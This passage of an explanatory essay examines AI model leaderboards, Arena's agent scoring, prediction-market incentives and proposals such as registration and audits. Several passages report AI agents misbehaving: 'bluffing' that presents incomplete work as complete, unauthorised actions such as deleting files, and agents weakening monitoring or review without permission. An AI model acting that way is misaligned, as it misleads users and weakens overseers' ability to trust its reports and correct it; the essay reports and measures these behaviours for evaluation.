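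Bettors can gain money without any connection to the companies. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Two of the largest such markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, offer contracts on the best AI model and use Arena's text board to decide who won. These are the December 2026 rules, as DeFi Rate describes them:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
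|---|---|---|
| What people bet on | A named model | A company |
| Check on 31 December (US Eastern time) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
| Board | Text, without style control | Text, without style control |
| If models tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher score, including unrounded decimals, then alphabetical order of companies |

Prediction markets have to produce a winner even when the top scores are statistically tied, so a fraction of a point can decide who gets paid. Markets with different rules can also settle differently on the same leaderboard. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi came first.

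The meaning of "best" has also changed between months. Polymarket's rules for September 2025 used scores without style control, according to Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*. Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model on October 31* shows that the October rules used scores with style control. Other contracts pay out if any model reaches a certain score by the end of 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* lists about $95,000 of trades in them. If Arena raised its whole scale, those contracts could pay out without any model improving.

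DeFi Rate's monthly figures for August 2025 to October 2026 total about $202 million of trades on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly total peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. The exchanges calculate these sums differently. The sums also greatly overstate what one cheat could win, because they count every trade, including resales of the same contract.

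Castle's post explains when manipulating votes would be profitable. Suppose a bettor holds contracts that pay $100,000 if a company wins, and false votes raise its chance from 20% to 70%. The votes add $50,000 to the contracts' expected value, so the scheme is profitable on average only if it costs less than that. Close races are the most tempting because they need the fewest false votes. A fixed deadline also helps, since the votes need to last only until the leaderboard is checked to settle the market, even if Arena deletes them the next day.

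Something similar may have happened with music. In June 2026, the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, which Kalshi's traders had given about a 2.5% chance of happening. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bet. Castle found no public proof that a bettor bought the streams and no evidence that Todd or his team was involved.

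Markets can reduce the temptation to manipulate votes by limiting the size of bets or delaying payment until the source has checked for fraud. Polymarket's December rules delay the market's resolution if Arena's site is down when the rankings are due to be checked, but DeFi Rate's summary mentions no delay for suspicious votes.

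## Attention, traffic and usefulness

Few of Arena's visitors have a financial stake in the ranking. They come for free answers and early access to new models, and Arena needs them because it sells their judgements. Visits, votes and headlines are forms of attention, and a site can gain them without improving anyone's work. A leaderboard can therefore attract a large audience without measuring usefulness.

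### What brings visitors to a voting site

Angelopoulos told Latent Space that Arena has to earn its users every day because they are "fickle" and can leave at any moment. Saving logged-in users' past conversations helped keep them. But the biggest jumps in traffic come from new models.

In early August 2025, Google put its image model Nano Banana on Arena. The model impressed visitors by keeping a person recognisable while it changed the rest of a photo. According to Arena's *What is Nano Banana?*, testing before the release drew more than 5 million votes, over 2.5 million of them for this model. Arena had needed two years to collect its first 3 million votes.

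Arena needed far fewer than 2.5 million votes to rank Nano Banana. The model led the next one by 171 points, the largest lead in Arena's history, which means it would win about 73% of their battles. With 3,000 votes, its score would have had a margin of error of about ±12 points, far smaller than the lead. With 2.5 million, the margin was under half a point. The same number of votes could have given more than 800 models 3,000 each, but most of the voters came for Nano Banana and wouldn't have stayed to compare 800 obscure models.

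A voting site therefore has a commercial reason to favour new, strong and code-named models rather than cover all models evenly. An old model that a hospital still uses, or a small one that is good at Welsh, attracts few visitors, even if its users would like a precise score.

A popular model can also disturb rankings it doesn't compete in. After Nano Banana's release, Arena found that people were asking for pictures on its vision board, where models could answer questions about images but not produce them. Votes on these requests compared models on a task none of them could do. Arena began filtering out such requests on 2 September 2025 and did the same on its text board six days later.

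A model gets the most attention at launch, when it has the fewest votes. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which rate a model before enough people have voted. The scores come from programs trained on millions of earlier votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). They predict what voters will like, so they reproduce voters' mistakes and add prediction errors. They may also be least accurate for models unlike earlier ones.

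Arena's rivals face similar incentives. Sacra's *Design Arena* reports that Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees. Those users supplied data rather than revenue.

### What a high rank is worth to a provider

Nano Banana is also the best-known example of a model that became a commercial success after topping a leaderboard. Google released it on 26 August 2025, and within weeks the company's Gemini app had become the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, ahead of ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Nano Banana propels Gemini to top of iOS App Store downloads* reports 23 million new Gemini users since the launch and more than 500 million edited images.

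The Arena rank was only one possible cause. People could try the editor for free and post the results, which would have spread the news even without a leaderboard. Keegan, in *This is bananas*, also credits Google's video generator, Veo 3. When Google added Veo 3 to the iPhone app on 27 August, the app rose from 66th to 38th place overnight, a week before the update that included Nano Banana. The download figures show that a good and entertaining model can bring in millions of users, but they can't separate the effect of the model from that of its rank.

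Share prices are even harder to interpret. A company worth $2.5 trillion gains or loses $25 billion whenever its shares move by 1%, so a gain of a few billion dollars from a leaderboard result would be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's price movement.

A better test would use near-ties, where chance determines which model ranks first. Researchers could collect many such cases and compare downloads, press coverage and share prices for the narrow winners and narrow losers. The two groups would be about equally good on average, so any lasting difference would come from ranking first.

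Providers can also use Arena's votes to train their next models, a benefit that doesn't depend on publicity. In October 2026, Arena described a training method that combined 5 million of its votes with explicit scoring rules. The method moved FLUX.2-dev, an image model that anyone can download, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. This is strong evidence that the votes help a model rise on the leaderboard, but weaker evidence that the images became more useful to someone like a packaging designer, because the voters who judged the result came from the same site as those who supplied the training data.

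### How Agent Arena scores models

Voting on pairs of answers suits short questions better than it suits agents, which are models that use tools, such as web search or a computer's command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Few visitors would supervise two agents through the same long job. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, which uses sessions in which a person works with one agent, for example to build a website or analyse a company's accounts.

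In one week, users brought 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks, research 10.8% and planning 10.6%. About three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. Users downloaded files more than 50,000 times, or roughly once for every three tasks.

Arena chooses the model for each session at random, so every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. If programmers chose for themselves, they might give their hardest bugs to Claude, which could then fail more often than a weaker model given only easy jobs. Arena (2026) explains in its guide to Agent Mode that it doesn't reveal the model even after the user has given feedback, so users can't easily favour a brand they like.

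Arena then looks for signs of success or failure in the record of each session. It began with five signals.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 | Changes by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | None |
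| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | Also credits work that needs no correction |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from an error on the command line | Renamed Bash Reliability; counts failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | Dropped from the index |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an average one. Let y be a session's result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the chance that Arena would assign the model that handled the session. If every model counts equally in the average, the calculation in its simplest form is

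effect of model A = (average y in A's sessions) − (Σ y/p) / (Σ 1/p)

Dividing by p gives more weight to sessions with rarely assigned models. Suppose Arena sends 60% of 1,000 sessions to model A, 30% to model B and 10% to model C.

| Model | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 420 | 70% | +13.3 |
| B | 300 | 180 | 60% | +3.3 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40% | −16.7 |

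The weighted average is (420/0.6 + 180/0.3 + 40/0.1) / 3,000, or 56.7%, which equals the plain average of the three success rates. Without the weights, the average would be 64% because A handled most sessions, and B would appear below average. Arena repeats the calculation for each signal and averages the effects to get the headline score. It also gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking keeps up as new models and kinds of task arrive.

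An effect depends on the other models in the comparison. If a model D with a 90% success rate joined the list, the average would rise to 65% and B's effect would fall from +3.3 to −5, although B's own success rate had not changed. Two scores published months apart therefore can't show whether a model improved.

The margin of error depends on how many sessions give a usable signal. If 40 models shared that week's tasks equally and every task produced a clear success or failure, each model's success rate would have a margin of about ±1.6 percentage points. If users clicked a button on only one task in ten, the margin would be about ±5 points.

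### What Arena changed by November 2026

Two of the original signals had a flaw that random assignment could not remove. Steerability measured only how agents responded when users corrected them. Suppose that in 100 replies each, model M needs correcting 40 times and fixes 30 of the mistakes, while model N needs correcting ten times and fixes six. M would score 75% and N 60%, although M would leave ten mistakes unfixed and N only four. Arena acknowledged that the score gave no credit for getting things right the first time, which put the newest models at a disadvantage. Since 30 September it has evaluated every reply it can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily than one that the agent resolves immediately.

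Bash recovery had the same flaw, since a model that made no command-line errors got no credit for avoiding them. The old rules also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. On 12 October Arena changed the score to failures per command and had an AI judge decide which failures were the agent's fault. In November, one passage in its guide to Agent Mode still described the old score.

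Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This bias should matter less when judges decide whether a command failed because of a typing mistake, since that question is narrower than choosing between answers and its answer can be checked. Arena could test this by comparing judges from different companies.

The revised index of 18 November weights its four remaining signals equally. Three of them (task completion, praise and steerability) depend on how users react. Their share of the score rose from 60% in June to 75% because Arena dropped tool hallucination, one of the two signals that came from the agent's own actions. The change may be sensible if leading models rarely call tools that don't exist, since a signal that is the same for every model can't rank them. But it makes the index depend more on whether users can recognise good work.

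### Whether clicks and praise escape the problems of votes

People using Agent Mode often have a finished product to judge. If an agent builds a website and the page doesn't load, the user sees this and complains, however confident the agent sounded. Users have also spent time on the job and want to use the result. These are advantages over a vote cast after one reading, especially for tasks that people can check by trying the result.

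They are much smaller when errors stay hidden. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to match a year of receipts to bank payments. The agent skips March, reports that everything balances, and gets an approving click and a thank-you, which both count in its favour. The accountant finds the gap six months later. Arena itself found cases in which an agent presented incomplete work as complete, and called this "bluffing". It described them as rarer than openly incomplete work, but more consequential.

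Missing clicks can also make equally successful models look different. Suppose models X and Y each complete 70 of 100 tasks. With X, one user in five clicks a button whatever the outcome, which produces 14 approvals and 6 disapprovals, a success rate of 70%. Y works faster, and half of the satisfied users who would have clicked take the file and leave instead. Y gets 7 approvals and 6 disapprovals, or 54%. If Arena counts only tasks with a click, X leads by 16 points even though both models complete the same number of tasks. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the model affects who clicks.

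A warm, flattering agent may also earn more praise for the same work. OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal, ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Because each user sees only one agent, a user who has never seen a better result may approve a mediocre one.

Arena sometimes replaces the model in the middle of a session if the next response is likely to fail. This helps the user but complicates measurement, because an unreliable model would look better than it is if Arena dropped the session or credited the first model with its replacement's responses.

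Since August, users have been able to connect Agent Mode to GitHub, where programmers store and review code, and the agent can submit its changes for approval. The user's decision whether to merge those changes affects the project, so it could be firmer evidence of usefulness than a click on a feedback button. The index's four signals don't include this decision, though Arena tracks other behaviours that may be added later.

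### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena released the Alignment Index, a second ranking based on agent sessions. It compares 27 models across about 90,000 sessions and counts three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as deleting files without permission. False attribution means crediting the user with something the evidence contradicts. Deceptive completion means claiming a task is finished when it isn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones.

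This index measures something that users' approval can miss. In the shop owner's case, it could count the false report as a failure. Permission also matters more now because users have been able to connect an agent to their email and online storage since late October.

The name "deceptive completion" suggests intent, which a session record may not reveal. An agent that loses track of a long conversation may wrongly claim that it ran a test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary errors, which are failures of reliability, from cases where a model conceals information or breaks an instruction to pursue an objective. Both can do the user equal harm, but they need different remedies.

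Better scores may also reflect greater skill rather than greater honesty. Suppose an old model fails 20% of its tasks and a new one fails 5%, and each falsely claims success in one of every ten failures. The old model makes a false claim in 2% of tasks and the new one in 0.5%. The index would show a fourfold improvement, although the new model is no more honest about its failures. Reporting false claims as a share of failed tasks would separate honesty from skill.

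*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post, found that agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of the coding sessions it examined and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. If severe overselling were equally common in Agent Mode, it would affect about 750 of the roughly 42,000 coding tasks in the week Arena described. The post warns against using its figures to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random.

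Measuring the rate of rare failures precisely takes many sessions. If the 27 models had equal shares of the 90,000 sessions, each would have about 3,300. A failure rate of 1.8% would then have a margin of error of about ±0.5 percentage points, so the index couldn't reliably distinguish a model at 1.8% from one at 2.2%.

Researchers can provoke rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 written scenarios covering 37 behaviours, using an AI scorer checked against human judges. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. Written scenarios give every model the same test, but they can't show how often those situations arise when people use agents for their own work.

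### Rankings by usage

OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they process rather than by votes. A developer whose customers complain about wrong answers can switch models the same day, so continued use reflects experience that a voter doesn't have.

The amount of text a model processes doesn't measure how many satisfied customers it has. Suppose 1,000 developers use a concise model that processes 2,000 tokens per task, and 300 use a wordy one that processes 10,000. If each developer runs one task, the wordy model processes 3 million tokens and the concise one 2 million, so the wordy model ranks first with less than a third as many users. One company running a large automated job could also push a model to first place.

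Customers also choose models for their price and speed, or out of habit. A cheap model that sorts support emails adequately may process far more text than the one a lawyer trusts with a contract. The ranking also excludes traffic that companies send directly to a provider. Usage rankings are therefore a good guide to what OpenRouter's customers find worth paying for, but not to which model does a hard job best.

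### Tests that an operator runs again

Artificial Analysis gives each new model the same questions, so crowd taste and free promotions don't affect the result. The tests have right answers or a fixed marking method, and models lose points for errors that a casual reader would miss.

Models eventually do so well on any fixed test that it no longer separates them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 replaced three widely used tests and moved from knowledge questions towards business tasks. GPT-5.2 led the new version with 51 points. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 50 on the version in use in April 2025, when it was already behind the leaders. The scores are almost equal because the test became harder, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

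A model's rank on a single index also depends on how the index weights its parts. Version 5 gives its four subject areas equal weight. Suppose model M scores 70 on knowledge work and 50 on the other three areas, while model N scores 50 on knowledge work and 60 on the others. N leads the index by 57.5 to 55. An accounting firm that needs only knowledge work would still be better off with M, which scores 20 points higher in that area, so the separate results are more useful to the firm than the index.

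### Code that a maintainer would accept

Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 applies the standard of a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. A maintainer can reject a change that passes every automatic test because it is hard to read, alters unrelated files or will cause trouble later. This standard is therefore closer to what working programmers need than a test that only runs the code.

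The number of accepted changes measures only part of an agent's usefulness. Suppose each accepted change saves a programmer an hour. Agent A gets 50 out of 100 changes accepted, but its failures look plausible and take 50 minutes each to reject. Agent B gets 40 out of 100 accepted, and its failures are obvious and take ten minutes each to reject. After subtracting the time spent on failures, A saves about 8 hours and B saves 30, but A ranks higher on accepted changes. An accepted change may also contain a fault that appears only after release, or add a feature that nobody uses.

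Cognition's conflict of interest as a seller of coding agents isn't unusual. Factory, which also sells agents, quotes a vote-based ranking in its documentation page *Agent Arena* (2025), which is unrelated to Arena's board of the same name. Factory's own agent, Droid, leads the ranking by 29 points, which implies that it wins about 54% of battles against OpenAI's Codex, in second place. Droid may deserve first place, but a seller has little reason to quote a ranking in which its product does poorly.

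Arena now also promotes its own product on a leaderboard it runs. The product, Max, picks a model for each request. In October 2026, Arena announced that Max performed as well as the leading models in Agent Arena while costing 37% less than the top ones.

### Whether rank predicts results at work

The most direct evidence would compare models' leaderboard positions with how well people did their jobs using those models. A correlation between two leaderboards can't replace this. For example, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between French votes and Epoch AI's index, but neither ranking measures job performance.

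Even if a leaderboard's scores correlate strongly with results at work across all models, they may be of little help in choosing among the leaders. Suppose the correlation across the whole list is 0.72, and a buyer considers only a top group whose scores have 30% of the whole list's standard deviation. If the relationship is equally strong and equally noisy at every level, the correlation within that group is only about 0.30. The leaderboard would still help the buyer rule out the bottom half.

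A study would also need many models. If researchers tested ten models and found a correlation of 0.6 between rank and results at work, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero, meaning no correlation.

Several findings suggest that a good average score can leave out what matters at work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tested 15 agents on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability, such as whether an agent behaves the same way each time. It found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. An agent that succeeds at a monthly sales report 80% of the time has only a 7% chance of completing all twelve in a year. Another agent with the same 80% average across its tasks might complete the report every time but always fail at some other task. Many businesses would prefer the second agent, because they would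 know which jobs to keep for people.

Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding tools in September 2026 and found that the choice of tool could change the cost greatly even when success rates were similar. It also found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice because they took more steps or needed more messages before the user was satisfied. A model at half the price per token costs 50% more for the same job if it uses three times as many tokens, and a ranking based only on quality doesn't show this difference.

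## Rules that could keep rankings honest and useful

A rule that prevents one failure can leave others in place. If Arena published the score of every private variant, providers couldn't hide their weaker results, but voters would still reward a confident wrong answer. Leaderboards therefore need different rules for different failures, and most of these rules cause someone to lose money, secrecy or visitors.

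### The five recommendations and Arena's policy

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in their audit and sent them to Arena before publishing. Arena called some of their suggestions constructive and promised some changes. The table compares the five recommendations with Arena's current policy.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Arena's current policy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
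| Publish every score, with no retraction | Providers publish only their best result | Exposes unfinished products | Only the provider sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant | Not met |
| Cap private variants per provider | Best-of-N testing and extra data for large providers | Less feedback during development | Several variants allowed, with no stated number | Not met |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Open models disappear sooner | Battles go to some weaker models | Arena may retire models for age or price, with no balance between groups | Not met |
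| Choose pairings by uncertainty | Some models get far more battles than others | Visitors see the leading models less often | Public models typically have equal chances, with unspecified adjustments | Partly met |
| List all removed models | Silent retirement | Very little | Public list of models retired from battles | Met |

Of the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues, Arena has fully adopted only the easiest, a list of retired models. They wanted that list to also include models that Arena has stopped showing regularly but hasn't formally retired. They also asked Arena to report each quarter which models it had tested and how often it had shown them. Arena promises that models will "typically" get equal chances, but without such a report, nobody outside Arena can check how often they do.

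A ban on retraction would do most to stop selective disclosure, but it would also discourage private testing. Laboratories test half-finished models because bad results stay private. If every bad result became public, many would test elsewhere, and Arena would lose income as well as the code-named models that draw visitors. Arena could reduce these losses by waiting until the provider launches a model, then publishing all the variants' scores under labels such as "variant 12". Its 2025 policy allowed something similar for vote data. Arena could release votes on models that had never reached the public leaderboard, with "anonymous" in place of their names.

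A cap on how many variants each provider can test at once would shrink the gain from choosing among them. Singh and colleagues gave a cap of three as an example. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three equally good variants scores about 5 points too high on average, compared with 13 points for the best of 27. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner of three beats the average variant by about 18 points, compared with 42 for the winner of 27.

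But a limit on concurrent tests doesn't limit the total. A provider that tested three new variants a week would test 36 in twelve weeks, more than the 27 that the audit attributed to Meta. Singh and colleagues also suggest a cap for each model launch, which would limit the total if Arena could decide which variants belong to which launch. Either cap would probably hurt small laboratories more than large ones. Google can test variants on users of its own chatbot, while a start-up may have no other source of blind votes.

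A simpler remedy for luck, not among the five, is to count only the votes that arrive after release. Arena can already do this. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the results of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to Arena's changelog, which gives no reason.

### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has long dealt with selective disclosure. A drug company could run several trials, or measure several outcomes in one trial, and publish only the favourable results. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that, from 2005, they would consider only trials whose organisers had registered them before recruiting the first patient. Registration lets readers see which trials were never published.

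*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed between the two periods. Ordinary heart treatment improved, for example, which left new drugs less room to help.

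Registration also needs someone to check it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals with the plans their researchers had filed. It found misreported outcomes in 58, and Goldacre's team wrote to the journal each time. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met a one-year legal deadline for posting results.

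Arena would find enforcement easier than a medical regulator does, because it runs every test itself and already holds the results. A register could protect providers' secrets in the following way:

1. Before the first battle, Arena records the provider, the number of variants, the votes each will receive and the launch they are meant for.
2. Arena publishes a digital fingerprint of the record. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match it if anyone changed a word.
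3. When the provider releases a model, or after a year if it releases none, Arena publishes the record with every variant's score.

Readers could use the scores to estimate how much of the winner's lead came from luck. Rivals would learn how a laboratory develops its models, and might guess from a burst of new fingerprints that a launch was near, though Arena could hide the timing by publishing the fingerprints in monthly batches. With registration, readers would know how many variants a provider had to choose from, but the provider could still choose the one that best suits Arena's voters.

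### Limiting what repeated tests reveal

Another approach makes extra attempts less valuable. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which entrants submit predictions many times and a leaderboard scores them on hidden data. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and an entrant can combine this information across submissions.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then combines all the sheets by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined sheet scores about 60% on this test but would score about 50% on new questions.

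Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it is clearly better than the last one shown:

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Show the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. If a later submission beats the score on display by more than one step, show its score, rounded. Otherwise, show the old score again.

| Submission | Real score | Score it must beat | Score shown |
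|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 82.8% | 82% | 83% |

The entrant never learns that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1. The attack with random sheets fails for the same reason. If the display shows 50%, only about 2% of the sheets beat it by more than a point, and once one of them has raised it to 51%, almost none can reach 52%. So the entrant learns something from only a handful of the 1,000 sheets, too few to combine.

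Let n be the number of hidden test items and k the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the gap between the displayed score and the true quality of the best submission is, up to a constant, at most

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between reported and true scores can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. With 10,000 items, going from 1,000 submissions to a million makes √(k/n) 32 times as large but raises the Ladder's limit on the gap by about 13%. Blum and Hardt also replayed real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking was similar to Kaggle's.

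Arena has no fixed set of answers to learn, because visitors keep bringing new prompts, but a similar rule would limit the gain from luck. Suppose Arena revealed a variant's score only if it beat the provider's last revealed score by 18 points, twice the standard error of the difference between two scores from 3,000 votes each. A provider that tested 27 equally good variants would then score about 4.5 points too high on average, compared with 13 without the rule.

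The rule would hide some real improvements. A variant that was truly 10 points better than the first would pass the 18-point threshold only about one time in five. The rule would also do little against tailoring while Arena shares conversations from private tests, because a laboratory can see from them which answers voters liked, even without a score. The Ladder is better suited to fixed tests, especially those that let companies submit many times and give them only a score.

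### Paying auditors from a common pool

Registration and the Ladder limit what providers can do with their results, but they do not address an evaluator's fear of losing a customer. The best evidence on that problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), reports a two-year experiment they ran there with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers remeasured a random sample of the plants to check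 the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true pollution was usually higher. For airborne particles, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of audits. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable reading. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

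This is stronger evidence than the history of bond ratings, because the researchers assigned the payment system at random and measured the truth independently. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how well the pool would have worked without the repeat measurements.

Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a similar pool in AI, an AI Assessment Fund to which the leading AI companies would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest laboratories, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A pool would protect an evaluator from pressure from a single customer, but not from the companies as a group if they controlled the fund. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants had no say in auditor assignments.

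A fund could pay for the public ranking and leave private product research to the market. Each provider would pay the fund a fixed fee per released model, and the fund would choose which operator tested it. But only a few operators run large voting sites, and their visitors differ, so readers couldn't compare the scores if the fund sent one model to Arena and its rival to Scale AI. The fund would have to send every model to at least two operators, which would raise the cost.

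Arena could more easily copy the repeat measurements, which would also address the gap between preference and correctness. An independent panel could take a random sample of votes and check the winning answers for factual errors. If an expert charged $100 an hour and needed 15 minutes per battle, checking 1,000 battles a month would cost $25,000, or about 0.3% of Arena's monthly sales in June 2026. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share of winning answers with errors to within about 3 percentage points. The estimate would cover only answers that can be true or false, so it would exclude writing such as wedding speeches.

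### Auditing the rater

Sacra compared Arena to Nielsen, which measures US television audiences. Nielsen has an outside auditor. After congressional hearings in the early 1960s cast doubt on audience figures, the industry set up a body now called the Media Rating Council, whose members include broadcasters and advertisers. A rating company that wants the council's accreditation must disclose its methods, open its operations to independent accountants and pay for the audit. The council's members can read the detailed findings, but the public learns mainly whether the company is accredited.

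The system has caught a real error. In 2021 the council estimated that Nielsen had understated television viewing by adults under 50 by 2% to 6% that February, during the pandemic. It suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings in September 2021 and restored it in April 2023. The council could press Nielsen to fix the fault, but broadcasters and advertisers went on using Nielsen's figures to price advertisements during the 19-month suspension because they had no equally established alternative.

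An auditor of Arena could see information that Arena withholds from the public, including its customers' names and the dates they began to pay. With all the votes, the auditor could recalculate the scores and compare them with the published ones. The auditor could also switch off each vote filter in turn to see whether any helped paying customers more than other providers, and compare how often Arena showed the two groups' models. Favouritism worth ten points, which outsiders can't detect in a sample of 145,000 battles, might be obvious in the complete records.

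The public would need to see only the auditor's conclusions, not any prompts or code names. But an audit of this kind only checks whether a rater follows its stated method, so Arena could pass even if its voters kept choosing wrong answers, as they did with the advice about cake tins.

### What AI companies let outside evaluators publish

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their work, on terms that show how companies can disclose information and still keep commercial secrets. These reviews concern safety, such as whether a model might deceive its users, and do not rank models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

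Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Arena would struggle to meet the second condition because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

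OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| Can the company block a report? | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Can it remove details? | Yes, any non-public information | Yes, if confidential |
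| Can it ask for a delay? | Not among the announced terms | Yes |

A company's right to remove details can deprive readers of important evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers know about the deletions because METR had kept the right to disclose that they had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

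Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right at OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will spend four months there and will be allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

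Critics think OpenAI has offered too little. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise. The pilots have only just begun, so nobody can yet judge how the assessors' reports will fare.

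Leaderboards could reserve the right to disclose what their scores leave out. Arena could keep its customers' names private and still note beside a score that the provider had bought evaluations in the past year, or had withheld the results of eleven other variants. The note would reveal little about the product, and readers would know how much to discount the score.

### Public money and its limits

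Governments and donors could fund a leaderboard so that it wouldn't need the companies it ranks as customers. France's voting site, Compar:IA, is a working example, though it has far fewer votes than Arena.

The ranking itself need not cost much. A site that tested 200 new models a year with 10,000 votes each, enough for margins of about ±7 points, would spend about $340,000 a year on model answers at the earlier rough estimate of 17 cents per vote. Staff would cost several times more, but the total would still be small beside the $450 million that Arena has raised. Much of Arena's spending goes on free answers for a large audience. A public site might not need such a large audience if it accepted wider margins or slower results.

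A small public leaderboard would still need enough voters. People come to Arena partly to use expensive and unreleased models, which providers would have less reason to supply to a small site. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for AI assessment as unpredictable and insufficient. This is a particular problem for a leaderboard because a ranking that stops for six months misses several generations of models.

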